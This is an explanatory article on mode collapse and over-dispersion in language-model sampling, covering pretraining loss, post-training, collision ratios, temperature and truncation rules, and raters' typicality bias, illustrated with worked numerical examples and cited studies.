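# Mode collapse and averaging in language-model sampling

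## What it means for a model's answers to match a population

A large language model is a program that continues text piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from a weighted list of candidates. Because the draws are random, a model given the same question a thousand times produces a range of answers. Researchers count how often each answer comes up and compare the counts with the answers people give, since they now use models in place of survey respondents and as a source of ideas and stories. The two often differ. Researchers call it *mode collapse* when a model's answers repeat or resemble one another more than people's do, and *over-dispersion* when they vary more than people's do. The answers can also fall in the wrong place, for instance at the average of people's answers or near what people consider ideal.

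The *population distribution* is how often each answer occurs among the people, or in the facts, used for comparison. The *model distribution* is how often the model gives each answer when given the same prompt many times.

Suppose the population is ten people who drink 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 7 cups of coffee a day. Their mean is 2 cups, their median is 1.5, and their mode (the most common answer) is 0. A model that answers as one of these people matches the population only if it gives 0 in about 30% of runs, 7 in about 10%, and so on for the other values.

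### How a model draws an answer

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which softmax turns into probabilities of 44, 33, 15 and 8 per cent.

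The program then draws one token according to these chances, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text, until it draws a token that marks the end. If it draws "all", "the" has a 77 per cent chance of coming next, so the chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 34 per cent. The probability of any complete answer is a product of this kind. For a one-token answer such as a number of cups, the model distribution is the list of probabilities for the digits. For longer answers, it adds together the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer, such as "two", "2 cups" and "a couple".

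*Decoding* is the rule that turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it gives the same answer in every run. Temperature and truncation, two other common settings, reshape the probabilities before sampling.

Nothing carries over from one run to the next. A model that has just answered "2" forty times is no less likely to answer "2" again, so variety across runs can come only from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. But when a model is asked for thirty answers in a single run, the network computes each new answer from input that includes the earlier ones.

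### What pretraining rewards

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, produces a *base model*, which only predicts text. At each position in the training text, the training program takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The average of these values is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the network to lower it.

This loss favours a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. Suppose that the text contains one statement from each of the ten coffee drinkers, alike except for the number. A model that gives 0 a probability of 0.3, 1 and 2 a probability of 0.2 each, and 3, 4 and 7 a probability of 0.1 each has the lowest possible average loss, 1.70 (in natural logarithms). A model that gives the six numbers equal probability has a loss of 1.79. One that puts 95 per cent on the mean, 2, and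 one per cent on each of the other five numbers has a loss of 3.69. If it put everything on 2, the loss would be infinite, because eight of the ten statements would have a probability of zero.

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) defines the target probability of a token after a given string as the number of times the token follows the string, divided by the number of times the string occurs. Most long strings occur once or never, so a model has to generalise from similar strings and cannot match the target exactly.

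*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) still gives a reason to expect an approximate match. The argument concerns the group of all texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. If the group's total probability is higher than its share of the training text, multiplying the probability of each text in the group by the same factor below one, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one, lowers the loss. If the total is too low, a factor above one lowers the loss. A network flexible enough to make this adjustment will have made it by the time training settles. Kalai and colleagues point out that this condition is weak, since a model that gives every string the same probability also meets it. But it fits the OpenAI results on GPT-4 that they reprint. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the model gave to the answer letters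 A, B, C and D closely matched how often those answers were correct before reinforcement learning, and matched less closely after it.

### Why text is not a survey

Even a model that matched its training text perfectly would reflect how often people write about things, not how often those things happen. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) named this distortion in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* and challenged the practice of inferring real-world frequencies from text. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, repeat the example that "people murder" appears more often than "people breathe" because breathing is too obvious to mention. "Green banana" is also more common than "yellow banana". According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), text generally underrepresents likely events and overrepresents unlikely ones. In the coffee example,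 the person who drinks seven cups a day has more reason to write about their coffee drinking than the three who drink none.

Collecting more text does not fix this. Kamath and colleagues searched LAION, a collection of about two billion image captions, for words of spatial relation such as "left of", and checked samples by hand. They estimate that only 0.1 per cent of captions describe a spatial relation, while the word "black" appears in 3.2 per cent. Counting and spatial relations appeared two to three times as often when annotators were asked to describe the same photographs in more detail. This happens because writers leave out what readers can take for granted. The evidence here comes from captions, but the same cause applies to most writing.

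Some people also write far more than others, and more is written in some languages than in others. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) reports that about 42 per cent of a late-2025 release of Common Crawl, a widely used archive of web pages, is in English, and 6.5 per cent is in Russian, the next most common language. A base model can therefore predict its training text very well and still poorly predict how a country would answer a poll.

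### The stages of post-training

Most people never use a base model. Developers turn it into an assistant by *post-training*, which usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example prompts with suitable answers. The loss is still cross-entropy, so this stage also rewards matching a distribution, now that of the example answers. *Preference training* uses judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgements to train a separate model to score answers, then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scoring model and trains the assistant on the pairs themselves. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026)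 describes how the instruction-following version of Olmo 3, an openly released family of models, went through SFT, DPO and this last kind of reinforcement learning in turn. This order is conventional but not required, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) also examines Olmo 3 models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

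A score or preference applies to a single answer. If all ten coffee drinkers judged "2" a slightly better reply than "7", a reward based on their judgements would be higher for "2" in every run, and the reward itself would give the model no incentive to answer "7" one time in ten. Developers can add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but the Olmo 3 reinforcement-learning stage had none.

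### Spread and location

A model's distribution can differ from the population's in spread (how much the answers vary) and in location (where they lie). *Averaging* involves both, because the answers lie near the population's mean and leave out the variation around it. A *shift towards the ideal* concerns location. If the coffee drinkers consider one cup a day best and a model's answers average 1.4 cups, that average lies between the ideal and the actual mean of 2.

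For spread, a convenient measure is the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. To compute it, square each answer's share and add up the squares. If *p*(*a*) is the share of answer *a*, then

C(*p*) = Σ *p*(*a*)².

For the ten coffee drinkers, the collision probability C is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.20. Its inverse, 1/C, is the *effective number* of answers, which is the number of equally common answers that would produce just as many matches. Here it is 5, one fewer than the six answers that occur, because 0 is more common than the rest. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) divides the model's collision probability by the population's to get the *collision ratio*, R. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 indicates over-dispersion. When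 R is 2, the model's effective number of answers is half the population's.

| Source of answers | Mean | Collision probability | Effective number | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten people | 2 | 0.20 | 5 | 1 |
| Model that always answers 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Model that always answers 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Model that gives 0 to 9 equal chances | 4.5 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Model that adds one cup to each person's answer | 3 | 0.20 | 5 | 1 |

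The model that always answers 2 has exactly the right mean but a fifth as many effective answers as the population. The model that always answers 0 has the same collision ratio and the wrong mean. The last model in the table is wrong about everybody but has a perfect ratio, because the ratio measures only how often answers match, regardless of which answers they are. Testing whether a model resembles a population therefore also requires a measure of location, such as the mean.

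The measure also depends on a rule for when two answers count as the same. For survey options or numbers the rule is obvious. Two stories or computer programs will almost never match word for word, so Skobelev and colleagues replace the yes-or-no match with a similarity score between 0 and 1 and average it over pairs. Some scores match human judgement better than others. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether two responses differed in a way that a user would care about. Counts of shared vocabulary agreed only moderately with these judgements (a correlation of 0.63). Language models given a description of what counts as a difference for the task agreed much better (0.90 or more), though the comparison used only 105 pairs of responses.

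The figure of 0.20 treats the ten people as the whole population, so two draws can pick the same person. If the ten are a sample from a larger population, these self-matches inflate the estimate, so Skobelev and colleagues count only pairs of distinct respondents. Five of the 45 possible pairs of coffee drinkers give the same answer, which gives 0.11 and an effective number of 9. The model that always answers 2 then has a collision ratio of 9 instead of 5. With hundreds of respondents, the correction is small.

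Skobelev and colleagues prove that a model's collision probability differs from the population's by at most the square root of the model's excess loss, which is its cross-entropy minus the lowest possible value (also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence). A model that predicts a population's answers almost perfectly must therefore have almost the right spread. For the model that gives the six coffee answers equal chances, the excess loss is about 0.10 and the limit is 0.31, while the true gap is 0.03. For the model with 95 per cent on the mean, the limit is above 1 and rules out nothing. The guarantee is therefore useful only when a model is already close to the population, which is harder to achieve for long texts because small errors add up from token to token. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier result showing that a model can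 predict almost as well as possible and still, in the worst case, produce long texts whose variety drifts further and further from that of real text.

Many studies report a single distance between the two distributions, which mixes spread with location. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far apart the answers are. The two measures can rank models differently. The model that always answers 0 is closer to the coffee drinkers by total variation than the model that always answers 2 (0.7 against 0.8), because more of them drink 0 cups than 2. The model that always answers 2 is closer by Wasserstein distance (1.6 against 2.0), because the drinkers' answers are on average closer to 2 than to 0.

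### What the prompt asks for

A collision ratio of 5 is not a fault in itself, because a model's answers need to match the group's spread only when it is asked to answer as a randomly chosen member. "How many cups of coffee does one of these people drink?" may instead be a request for a best estimate, which should be the same every time. The right estimate depends on how errors are penalised. The mean, 2, minimises the squared error, anything from 1 to 2 minimises the absolute error, and 0 is the answer most often exactly right. "How many cups should I drink?" is a request for a recommendation, in which the habits of ten strangers should carry little weight.

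Jain and colleagues sort prompts into eight types, which call for different kinds of variation. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one right answer, so any variation is an error. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many right answers, and a user who asks twice may want a different one. A request to roll an imaginary die has an exact target of one in six for each face. Variety is welcome in answers to "What is a good Mother's Day gift?", but there is no set amount, and the answers need not match how often people buy each gift. If a study finds little variety in answers to this last type of prompt, it shows that the model repeats itself. It would also show that the model misrepresents a population only if the prompt had asked for answers that match one.

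Researchers can also ask a model for the distribution itself, as in "What percentage of these people drink no coffee?", and a model may do this well but sample badly. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models the bias of a coin and asked for a flip. The probabilities of the tokens for heads and tails were far from the stated bias, although the models could state the bias correctly and write out thirty flips in about the right proportions. On opinion questions, GPT-4's stated percentages had an average total variation distance of 0.23 from people's answers. The distance for its next-token probabilities was 0.55, worse than giving every option an equal share (0.36). Newer models still show the gap. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports that for a large fraction of questions, the two methods disagree even on the most likely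 answer.

Post-training seems to widen the gap. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three base models and their post-trained counterparts on 59 questions about economic opinion from a Pew Research Center survey. In one condition, the model being tested repeatedly answered in free text as a single participant, and a second model sorted the replies into the survey's options. In the other, the model being tested stated the percentages directly. The base model did better as a participant in all three pairs, and the post-trained model did better at stating percentages in two, with the smallest pair almost level. For the largest pair, two versions of Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters, the total variation distance was 0.27 for the base model and 0.43 for the post-trained model when answering as a participant, and 0.22 and 0.19 when stating percentages.

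The base models' sampled answers were better only in a relative sense. By total variation, they were closer to the population's answers than an even split across the options in only 11 of 21 comparisons. By Wasserstein distance, they were closer in 20, so their errors were mostly between neighbouring options. The finding still matters for anyone who tests a model by asking it what people think, because a good score on that test is no evidence that the model's own answers will vary as people's do.

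### Mode collapse and model collapse

*Model collapse* is a different process from mode collapse. It can occur when developers train a model on text that an earlier model wrote, then train another on that model's output, and so on. Suppose each generation of a coffee model learns only from ten answers drawn from the previous generation. The chance that ten draws from the original population miss the seven-cup drinker is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35 per cent. Once that answer is missing from the sample, a model that only copies the frequencies it saw cannot produce it again. Other answers disappear in the same way until one is left.

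Mode collapse is identified by comparing one model with one population, and it can appear in a model trained entirely on human text. The literature does not always distinguish it from model collapse. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions in use. These include a steady rise in prediction error, the shrinking of variance towards zero and the disappearance of rare data. One of the eight is sometimes also called "mode collapse".

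The severity of the repeated loss depends largely on whether the original data stay in the training set. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) contrasts replacing the old data at each generation, as in the coffee example, with adding the new text to the old, which earlier work found to be stable in the long run. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) prove that under standard statistical assumptions a model can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. They also prove that without some of those assumptions, a model can collapse arbitrarily fast even with the real data still present. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the catastrophic forms of collapse avoidable because developers don't discard their old data in practice, but they take the threat to rare content seriously.

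The two processes can reinforce each other. On the web page *Generative AI mode collapse*, the writer Gwern uses "mode collapse" for the loss of variety that follows post-training. Gwern observes that models with no preference training of their own have come to imitate ChatGPT's narrow style because so much of its output has gone into other developers' training data.

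## What temperature and truncation do to the distribution

Decoding settings can narrow the range of a model's answers even when its probabilities before decoding match the population's. Temperature rescales the probabilities of all candidate tokens, and truncation removes some of the candidates. Programs often apply both at every token.

### Temperature, top-k, top-p and min-p

To apply a temperature *T*, the program divides every logit by *T* before the softmax. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to sum to one:

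*p*_T(*v*) = *p*(*v*)^(1/*T*) / Σ *p*(*w*)^(1/*T*), where the sum runs over all tokens *w*.

A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and as *T* approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent, 1/*T*, is 2, so the program squares the probabilities to get 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, then divides each by their sum, 0.38, to get about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

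Truncation rules keep the most likely tokens, set the rest to zero and rescale. They differ in where they stop:

- Top-k keeps the *k* most likely tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fraction *m* of the most likely token's probability.

With *p* at 0.7, top-p keeps the first two tokens, because the first has a probability of only 0.5 and the two together reach 0.8. Rescaling raises their probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375. The last column of the table gives the effective number of answers, the inverse of the collision probability.

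| Setting | First token | Second token | Third token | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.63 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 2.00 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 2.90 |
| Top-k with *k* = 2, top-p at 0.7, or min-p at 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 1.88 |

The three truncation rules give the same result here, but not in general. If 100 tokens are equally likely, top-k with *k* = 2 keeps two of them, top-p at 0.7 keeps 70 and min-p keeps all 100. When one token dominates, top-p can be the strictest. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives the example of "My name", after which GPT-2 assigns "is" a probability of 0.96. Top-p at 0.95 then removes every other continuation, including "was".

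*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) credits top-k to Fan and colleagues (2018), top-p to Holtzman and colleagues (2020) and min-p to Minh and colleagues (2025). Holtzman and colleagues wanted to stop text from degenerating. A vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens. Each unsuitable one has a tiny probability, but if together they add up to 1 per cent at each step, a text of 200 tokens has only a 13 per cent chance of avoiding them all. In *Lost in Sampling*, Awad, Conde and colleagues (2026) say truncation is meant to cut off this unreliable tail to keep the text grammatical and coherent.

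### Sharpening tokens and sharpening answers

A low temperature makes likely tokens likelier and unlikely tokens rarer, so its effect on whole answers depends on how the tokenizer divides them. A post on the forum LessWrong, *shorter tokens are more likely*, imagines a text in which Alice, Bob, Blake, Charles and Cathryn are equally likely to speak next. Lowering the temperature over whole names would leave all five at 20 per cent. But if the model writes the first letter as a separate token, "A" has a probability of 20 per cent, while "B" and "C" have 40 per cent each because two names begin with each letter. A temperature of 0.8 lowers "A" to 17.4 per cent and raises the others to 41.3 per cent, which makes Alice less likely to speak than any of the other four. Top-k sampling with *k* = 2 would exclude her.

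Sharpening token by token gives a different distribution from sharpening whole answers because the probabilities are rescaled differently. To sharpen whole answers, we raise each answer's probability to a power and divide by a total that is the same for every answer. When we sharpen tokens, the total at each step depends on the text so far. Below a temperature of 1, this total is smaller where the probability is spread over several continuations, so answers that pass through such a point gain probability at the expense of the rest, compared with sharpening whole answers. Sampling at a temperature of 1 without truncation avoids this because the token probabilities multiply to the model's original probability for the answer.

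To test the effect, the post's author trained two small models with GPT-2's architecture on web text, one with an ordinary tokenizer and one with a tokenizer that always split off the letter "c" at the start of a word. Under plain sampling, the models used words beginning with "c" about equally often. With top-k at 200, the second model's share was 3 percentage points higher. Adding a temperature of 0.8 widened the gap to 6 points, with about 10 per cent of the second model's words beginning with "c" against 4 per cent of the first's.

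Commenters reasonably objected that this is a toy setting. Standard tokenizers give common words their own token, so few words compete in this way. The bias could still affect rare words and names that share a first token, or phrases that share a first word. The post also suggests that the bias helps explain why certain words recur in AI writing, but the experiment did not test that.

### Human words that the filters remove

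Truncation removes suitable tokens along with unsuitable ones. Awad and colleagues measured how often this happens to less common English words. They drew 100 words at random from those ranked between 10,000th and 40,000th in frequency on the web, such as "crimson", "dubious" and "folly", and found each in ten passages from books published before 1919. They gave a model the 256 tokens before the word and checked whether the word was reachable, meaning that truncation would keep every token in it. The *Word Coverage Score* is the share of the 1,000 word-and-passage pairs in which the word is reachable.

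Under the default or recommended settings of six models, the score ranged from 5.9 to 23 per cent, and between 22 and 57 per cent of the words were unreachable in all ten of their passages. The base version of Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, had the lowest share of unreachable words, at 22 per cent, and the post-trained version had the highest, at 57 per cent. Both versions used the same settings, so the difference came from the probabilities the filter acted on. In most of the other families the gap between base and post-trained models was small, and in one the post-trained model did better. Averaged over matched pairs and settings, the score was 29.0 per cent for base models and 27.7 per cent for post-trained ones.

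Awad and colleagues overstate their result by calling the unreachable words "erased", because ten old passages cannot show that a model never uses a word. Their score also lacks a baseline. An author may have had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of choosing "crimson" at that point in the book. A model that predicted authors perfectly would give the word the same low probability, and the filter would still remove it.

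*The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) covers all the tokens in human-written books, news and encyclopedia articles, so its results can be used to estimate how much of the loss comes from the filter alone. On average, top-p at 0.9 would have excluded 8.0 per cent of the tokens that the writers chose, and top-p at 0.8 would have excluded 15.6 per cent. By design, these settings discard at most 10 and 20 per cent of the model's probability, so even a model that matched human writers exactly would lose up to those shares of their choices. The observed losses are within these limits, as one would expect from truncating a perfect model. If the exclusions were independent, only 19 per cent of twenty-token human passages would survive top-p at 0.9 intact.

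### Random numbers as a test with a known target

Turning the filters off removes this loss, but the answers then depend entirely on the model's own probabilities. Random numbers are a convenient test of those probabilities because the correct distribution is known exactly. Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, asked models for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, to two decimal places. In one version of the test, they computed the probability of every possible answer at a temperature of 1 without truncation, so decoding could not have caused any error.

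The models almost always gave valid numbers, but not evenly. Larger models came closer to the target, as did models given more examples in the prompt. An instruction-trained version of the smallest model did worse than the original. The best models had low error when the prompt included many examples. No model reliably beat randomly chosen distributions on a harder task, which was to produce sentences such as "the cat liked the mouse" from a small grammar with a stated probability for each rule.

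These were LLaMA models from 2023, the largest with 65 billion parameters, but the weakness has persisted. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), Zhao, Du and Wang tested 11 models on 15 distributions, asking for 1,000 numbers in one response and also sending separate requests. The models struggled to sample faithfully, and the researchers note that practitioners usually have the model write a program that calls a random-number library instead.

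### Order and shape

Uneven probabilities would matter less if a better decoding rule could even them out. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, examined whether one could, using 14 models from families that include Qwen, Llama and Olmo. They score a distribution on two scales from 0 to 1. *Validity* is the total probability of all valid answers. *Diversity* describes how evenly the valid answers share that probability:

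Div = e^*H* / |*V*|.

Here |*V*| is the number of valid answers and *H* is the entropy (the average of −ln *p*) of the model's distribution over them. Like 1/C, e^*H* is an effective number of answers, though it gives rare answers more weight. Suppose the task is to name a random US state. A model that always names Texas has a validity of 1 and a diversity of 1/50. A model that gives invalid answers half the time and otherwise names all fifty states equally often has a validity of 0.5 and a diversity of 1.

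Two properties of the next-token probabilities would allow high scores on both. A model has *order calibration* if every token that can lead to a valid answer is at least as likely as every token that cannot. It has *shape calibration* if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers it leads to. If "New" is a single token, it should have a probability of 8 per cent, because four of the fifty states begin with it, while "Texas" should have 2 per cent. Shape calibration treats all valid answers as equally good, which suits a request for a random state but not the simulation of a population. A model that reproduced the ten coffee drinkers' answers in the right proportions would fail shape calibration, because it would output 0 three times as often as 7.

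Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured the trade-off between validity and diversity exactly by using tasks whose valid answers they could list. The tasks were naming a state and writing two, three or four random digits. They computed the model's probability for each valid answer at a range of temperatures. At ordinary temperatures, a few answers were orders of magnitude more likely than the rest. Raising the temperature evened out the probabilities of the valid answers but gave still more probability to invalid ones. At a given level of validity, models lost more diversity as the string of digits got longer. The trade-off was worse again when the digits also had to meet a condition on their sum.

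Banayeeanzade and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the distribution, in which probabilities fall steeply over the first few ranks and then level off into a long tail. Temperature acts on both parts at once, so lowering it to suppress the tail also makes the top ranks less even. Suppose the ten digits fill the top ten ranks and each rank has a fixed fraction of the probability of the one before. If the digits must hold 99 per cent of the total probability, that fraction can be at most 0.63. The top digit then has a probability of about 37 per cent and the tenth about 0.6 per cent, and the effective number of digits is 5.6 instead of 10. Over four digits, diversity falls to 0.56 to the fourth power, or about 10 per cent of its maximum. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove more generally that, for curves of this form, every step that offers a choice at least halves the maximum diversity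 as the required validity approaches 1. Real curves are less regular, and the paper presents the theorem as an account of the mechanism, not a literal description of a model.

In this example, a program could solve the problem by keeping exactly the top ten tokens and raising the temperature until they were nearly equally likely. Temperature never changes the ranking, so the top ten would stay the same. But the program would need to be given the number ten. Banayeeanzade and colleagues therefore built an *oracle cutoff*, which is told how many tokens are valid at each step, but not which ones, and keeps that many from the top of the list.

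With the oracle, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored perfectly on both validity and diversity in the state task. The model had ranked the valid tokens first, and the ordinary rules did worse only because they cut the list in the wrong place. The right place changes from step to step, since many tokens can begin a state's name but only two names remain after "North". The oracle's scores were often close to perfect on free strings of digits, but fell well short when the digits had to meet the condition on their sum. In that case, the valid choices depend on the digits already written, and the model ranked invalid tokens above some valid ones.

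### Why no cutoff keeps every valid answer

A cutoff keeps every token above some rank and discards the rest. So if an invalid token ranks above a valid one, no cutoff, however it is chosen, can remove the invalid token without also removing the valid one.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues looked for such mixing of valid and invalid tokens in open-ended tasks, where nobody can list the valid answers. They forced the model to use a candidate token, let it finish by greedy decoding, and had a second model score the result for grammar, sense and overall quality. A token counted as valid if the text scored at least 9 out of 10. For a story by Qwen3.5-35B that began with "In", the top candidate was "2045", which led to a story about the last library. The token ranked 208th produced "Ineeded to write a story, so I did", which scored 7, below the threshold. The token ranked 507th, which made "Inebriated",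 and the token ranked 35,007th, "Darth", both led to sentences with full marks, so any cutoff that keeps either of them also keeps the invalid token ranked 208th.

The labels for the open-ended tasks are less certain than those for digits and states. The scoring model agreed with human raters on 81 per cent of 100 texts, so some of the apparent mixing must come from mistaken labels. The threshold is also strict, and "Inedible, the clock on the wall began to tick backwards" counted as invalid with a score of 8. The digit strings with a required sum are cleaner evidence of bad ordering because a program can check them without a judge. In the open-ended tasks, larger models did only slightly better. At cutoffs where 80 per cent of the kept tokens were valid, the share of valid continuations that were kept stayed low and did not rise steadily with model size.

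Small losses at each step compound. A rule that keeps 95 per cent of the valid continuations at each of 20 steps leaves 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 per cent, of the valid sequences reachable. Banayeeanzade and colleagues show that varying the cutoff from step to step does not prevent this. Suppose that at each of 30 steps, any cutoff that admits at most 1 per cent invalid tokens loses at least 5 per cent of the valid continuations. If 90 per cent of finished answers must be valid, at most ten steps can admit more than 1 per cent invalid tokens, because 0.99 to the eleventh power is below 0.90. The other twenty steps each lose at least 5 per cent of the valid continuations, so at most 36 per cent of the valid answers remain.

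The proof assumes the program draws evenly from the tokens it keeps. Real programs draw in proportion to probability, so an invalid token at rank 208 does much less damage than the theorem implies. But the steep probabilities that keep validity high also reduce diversity, because valid tokens at similar ranks come up very rarely too, and raising the temperature to recover them also brings back the invalid ones.

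Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested how much variety a perfect filter could recover by sampling only from tokens marked valid at the first two steps, then letting the model continue normally. They measured the average difference in meaning between the resulting texts on a scale from 0 to 1, and required every method to reach a validity of at least 0.8. The perfect filter scored 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best top-k setting, 0.29 for min-p, and 0.25 for both top-p and no filter. Its margin over top-k is modest compared with the reported spreads of about 0.14, but the intervention covered only two tokens. The filter is useful only as a diagnostic because it requires checking the candidate tokens in advance. A practical method would need some signal of validity besides rank.

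### Why post-trained models respond little to these settings

If a model puts nearly all its probability on one token, there is little for temperature or truncation to change. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this with the *branching factor*, the effective number of choices per token:

B = e^(*H*/*N*),

where *H* is the entropy of the model's complete outputs and *N* is their length in tokens. A branching factor of 3 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among three tokens at each step.

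Yang and colleagues compared base models with post-trained versions, mainly from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. The base models' branching factor, which is the effective number of choices at each step, was typically two to five times as high. At the start of an answer it could be ten times as high, with 12 effective choices for a base model and 1.2 after post-training. Preference training is one of the stages that sharpen the probabilities this way.

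A next-token distribution with probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 has about 1.2 effective choices. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 raises the top token's probability from 0.97 to 0.998, a change that few users would notice. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the same change in temperature raises the top token's probability from 0.50 to 0.61.

Yang and colleagues measured how temperature and truncation affect accuracy on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. When they moved from a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.9 to a temperature of 1 and no truncation, the accuracy of the base model Llama-3-70B fell from 78.0 to 63.5 per cent, while that of its post-trained version fell only from 78.5 to 75.9 per cent. The pattern was weaker in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, where the base model lost 31 per cent of its accuracy and the post-trained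 version lost 20 per cent. That 20 per cent loss exceeds the range they give for post-trained models, which is typically under 10 per cent. Accuracy is an indirect measure of how much a model's output varies, because a model can vary its wording a great deal and still choose the same option.

The branching factor usually falls as an answer grows longer, in both base and post-trained models. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued from its own output. A model's earlier words therefore narrow its later choices, whatever the decoding settings. When the researchers cut off one reasoning model's answers at a late point and sampled new continuations, accuracy dropped sharply. They recommend branching early to get several different attempts at a problem.

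### Which models still accept the settings

Users of several leading models can no longer choose these settings freely. Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Fable 5.2, and some values return an error. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, requires temperature to be 1 or unset and top-p to be unset or at least 0.99 and below 1, and it does not support top-k, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page. The restriction began with Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*.

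OpenAI has done something similar with its reasoning models. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's developer forum, reproduces an error message stating that the model supports only the default temperature of 1. A user-compiled table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists GPT-5.2 as an exception that accepts temperature and top-p when reasoning is off. Moonshot AI fixes both settings for Kimi K2.6 on its own service, with top-p at 0.95. Google is more permissive, and the example code in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets a temperature of 0 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

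People who run a downloadable model themselves can still use any sampling rule. With the restricted models, developers who want more varied answers have to change the prompt or ask for several answers at once. The limits also make results easier to interpret. When Claude Fable 5 runs with temperature at 1 and top-p at 0.99, truncation removes at most 1 per cent of the probability at each token, so if its answers cluster, the cause is almost certainly the model's own probabilities.

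## Raters' preference for familiar text and how training amplifies it

Decoding settings have little effect on a post-trained model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer. This concentration may come from the raters whose judgements developers use in preference training. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters prefer the more familiar of two equally good texts, and that training amplifies this *typicality bias* into mode collapse. They also propose a prompt that recovers some of the lost variety.

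The hypothesis that raters prefer familiar text comes from psychology. People tend to like things they have encountered often, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect, and they judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. A rater comparing two equally funny jokes about coffee may therefore choose the one with the more familiar pattern.

### Measuring typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues measure how typical a response is by the probability that a base model gives it, since base models give high probabilities to text that resembles their training data. They assume that the reward behind raters' judgements has this form:

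*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*_true(*x*, *y*) + α log π_ref(*y* | *x*) + ε(*x*).

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response, *r*_true is its true usefulness and π_ref(*y* | *x*) is its probability under the base model. The noise term ε(*x*) is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two of them. α is the strength of the bias, and if it is zero, raters judge on usefulness alone.

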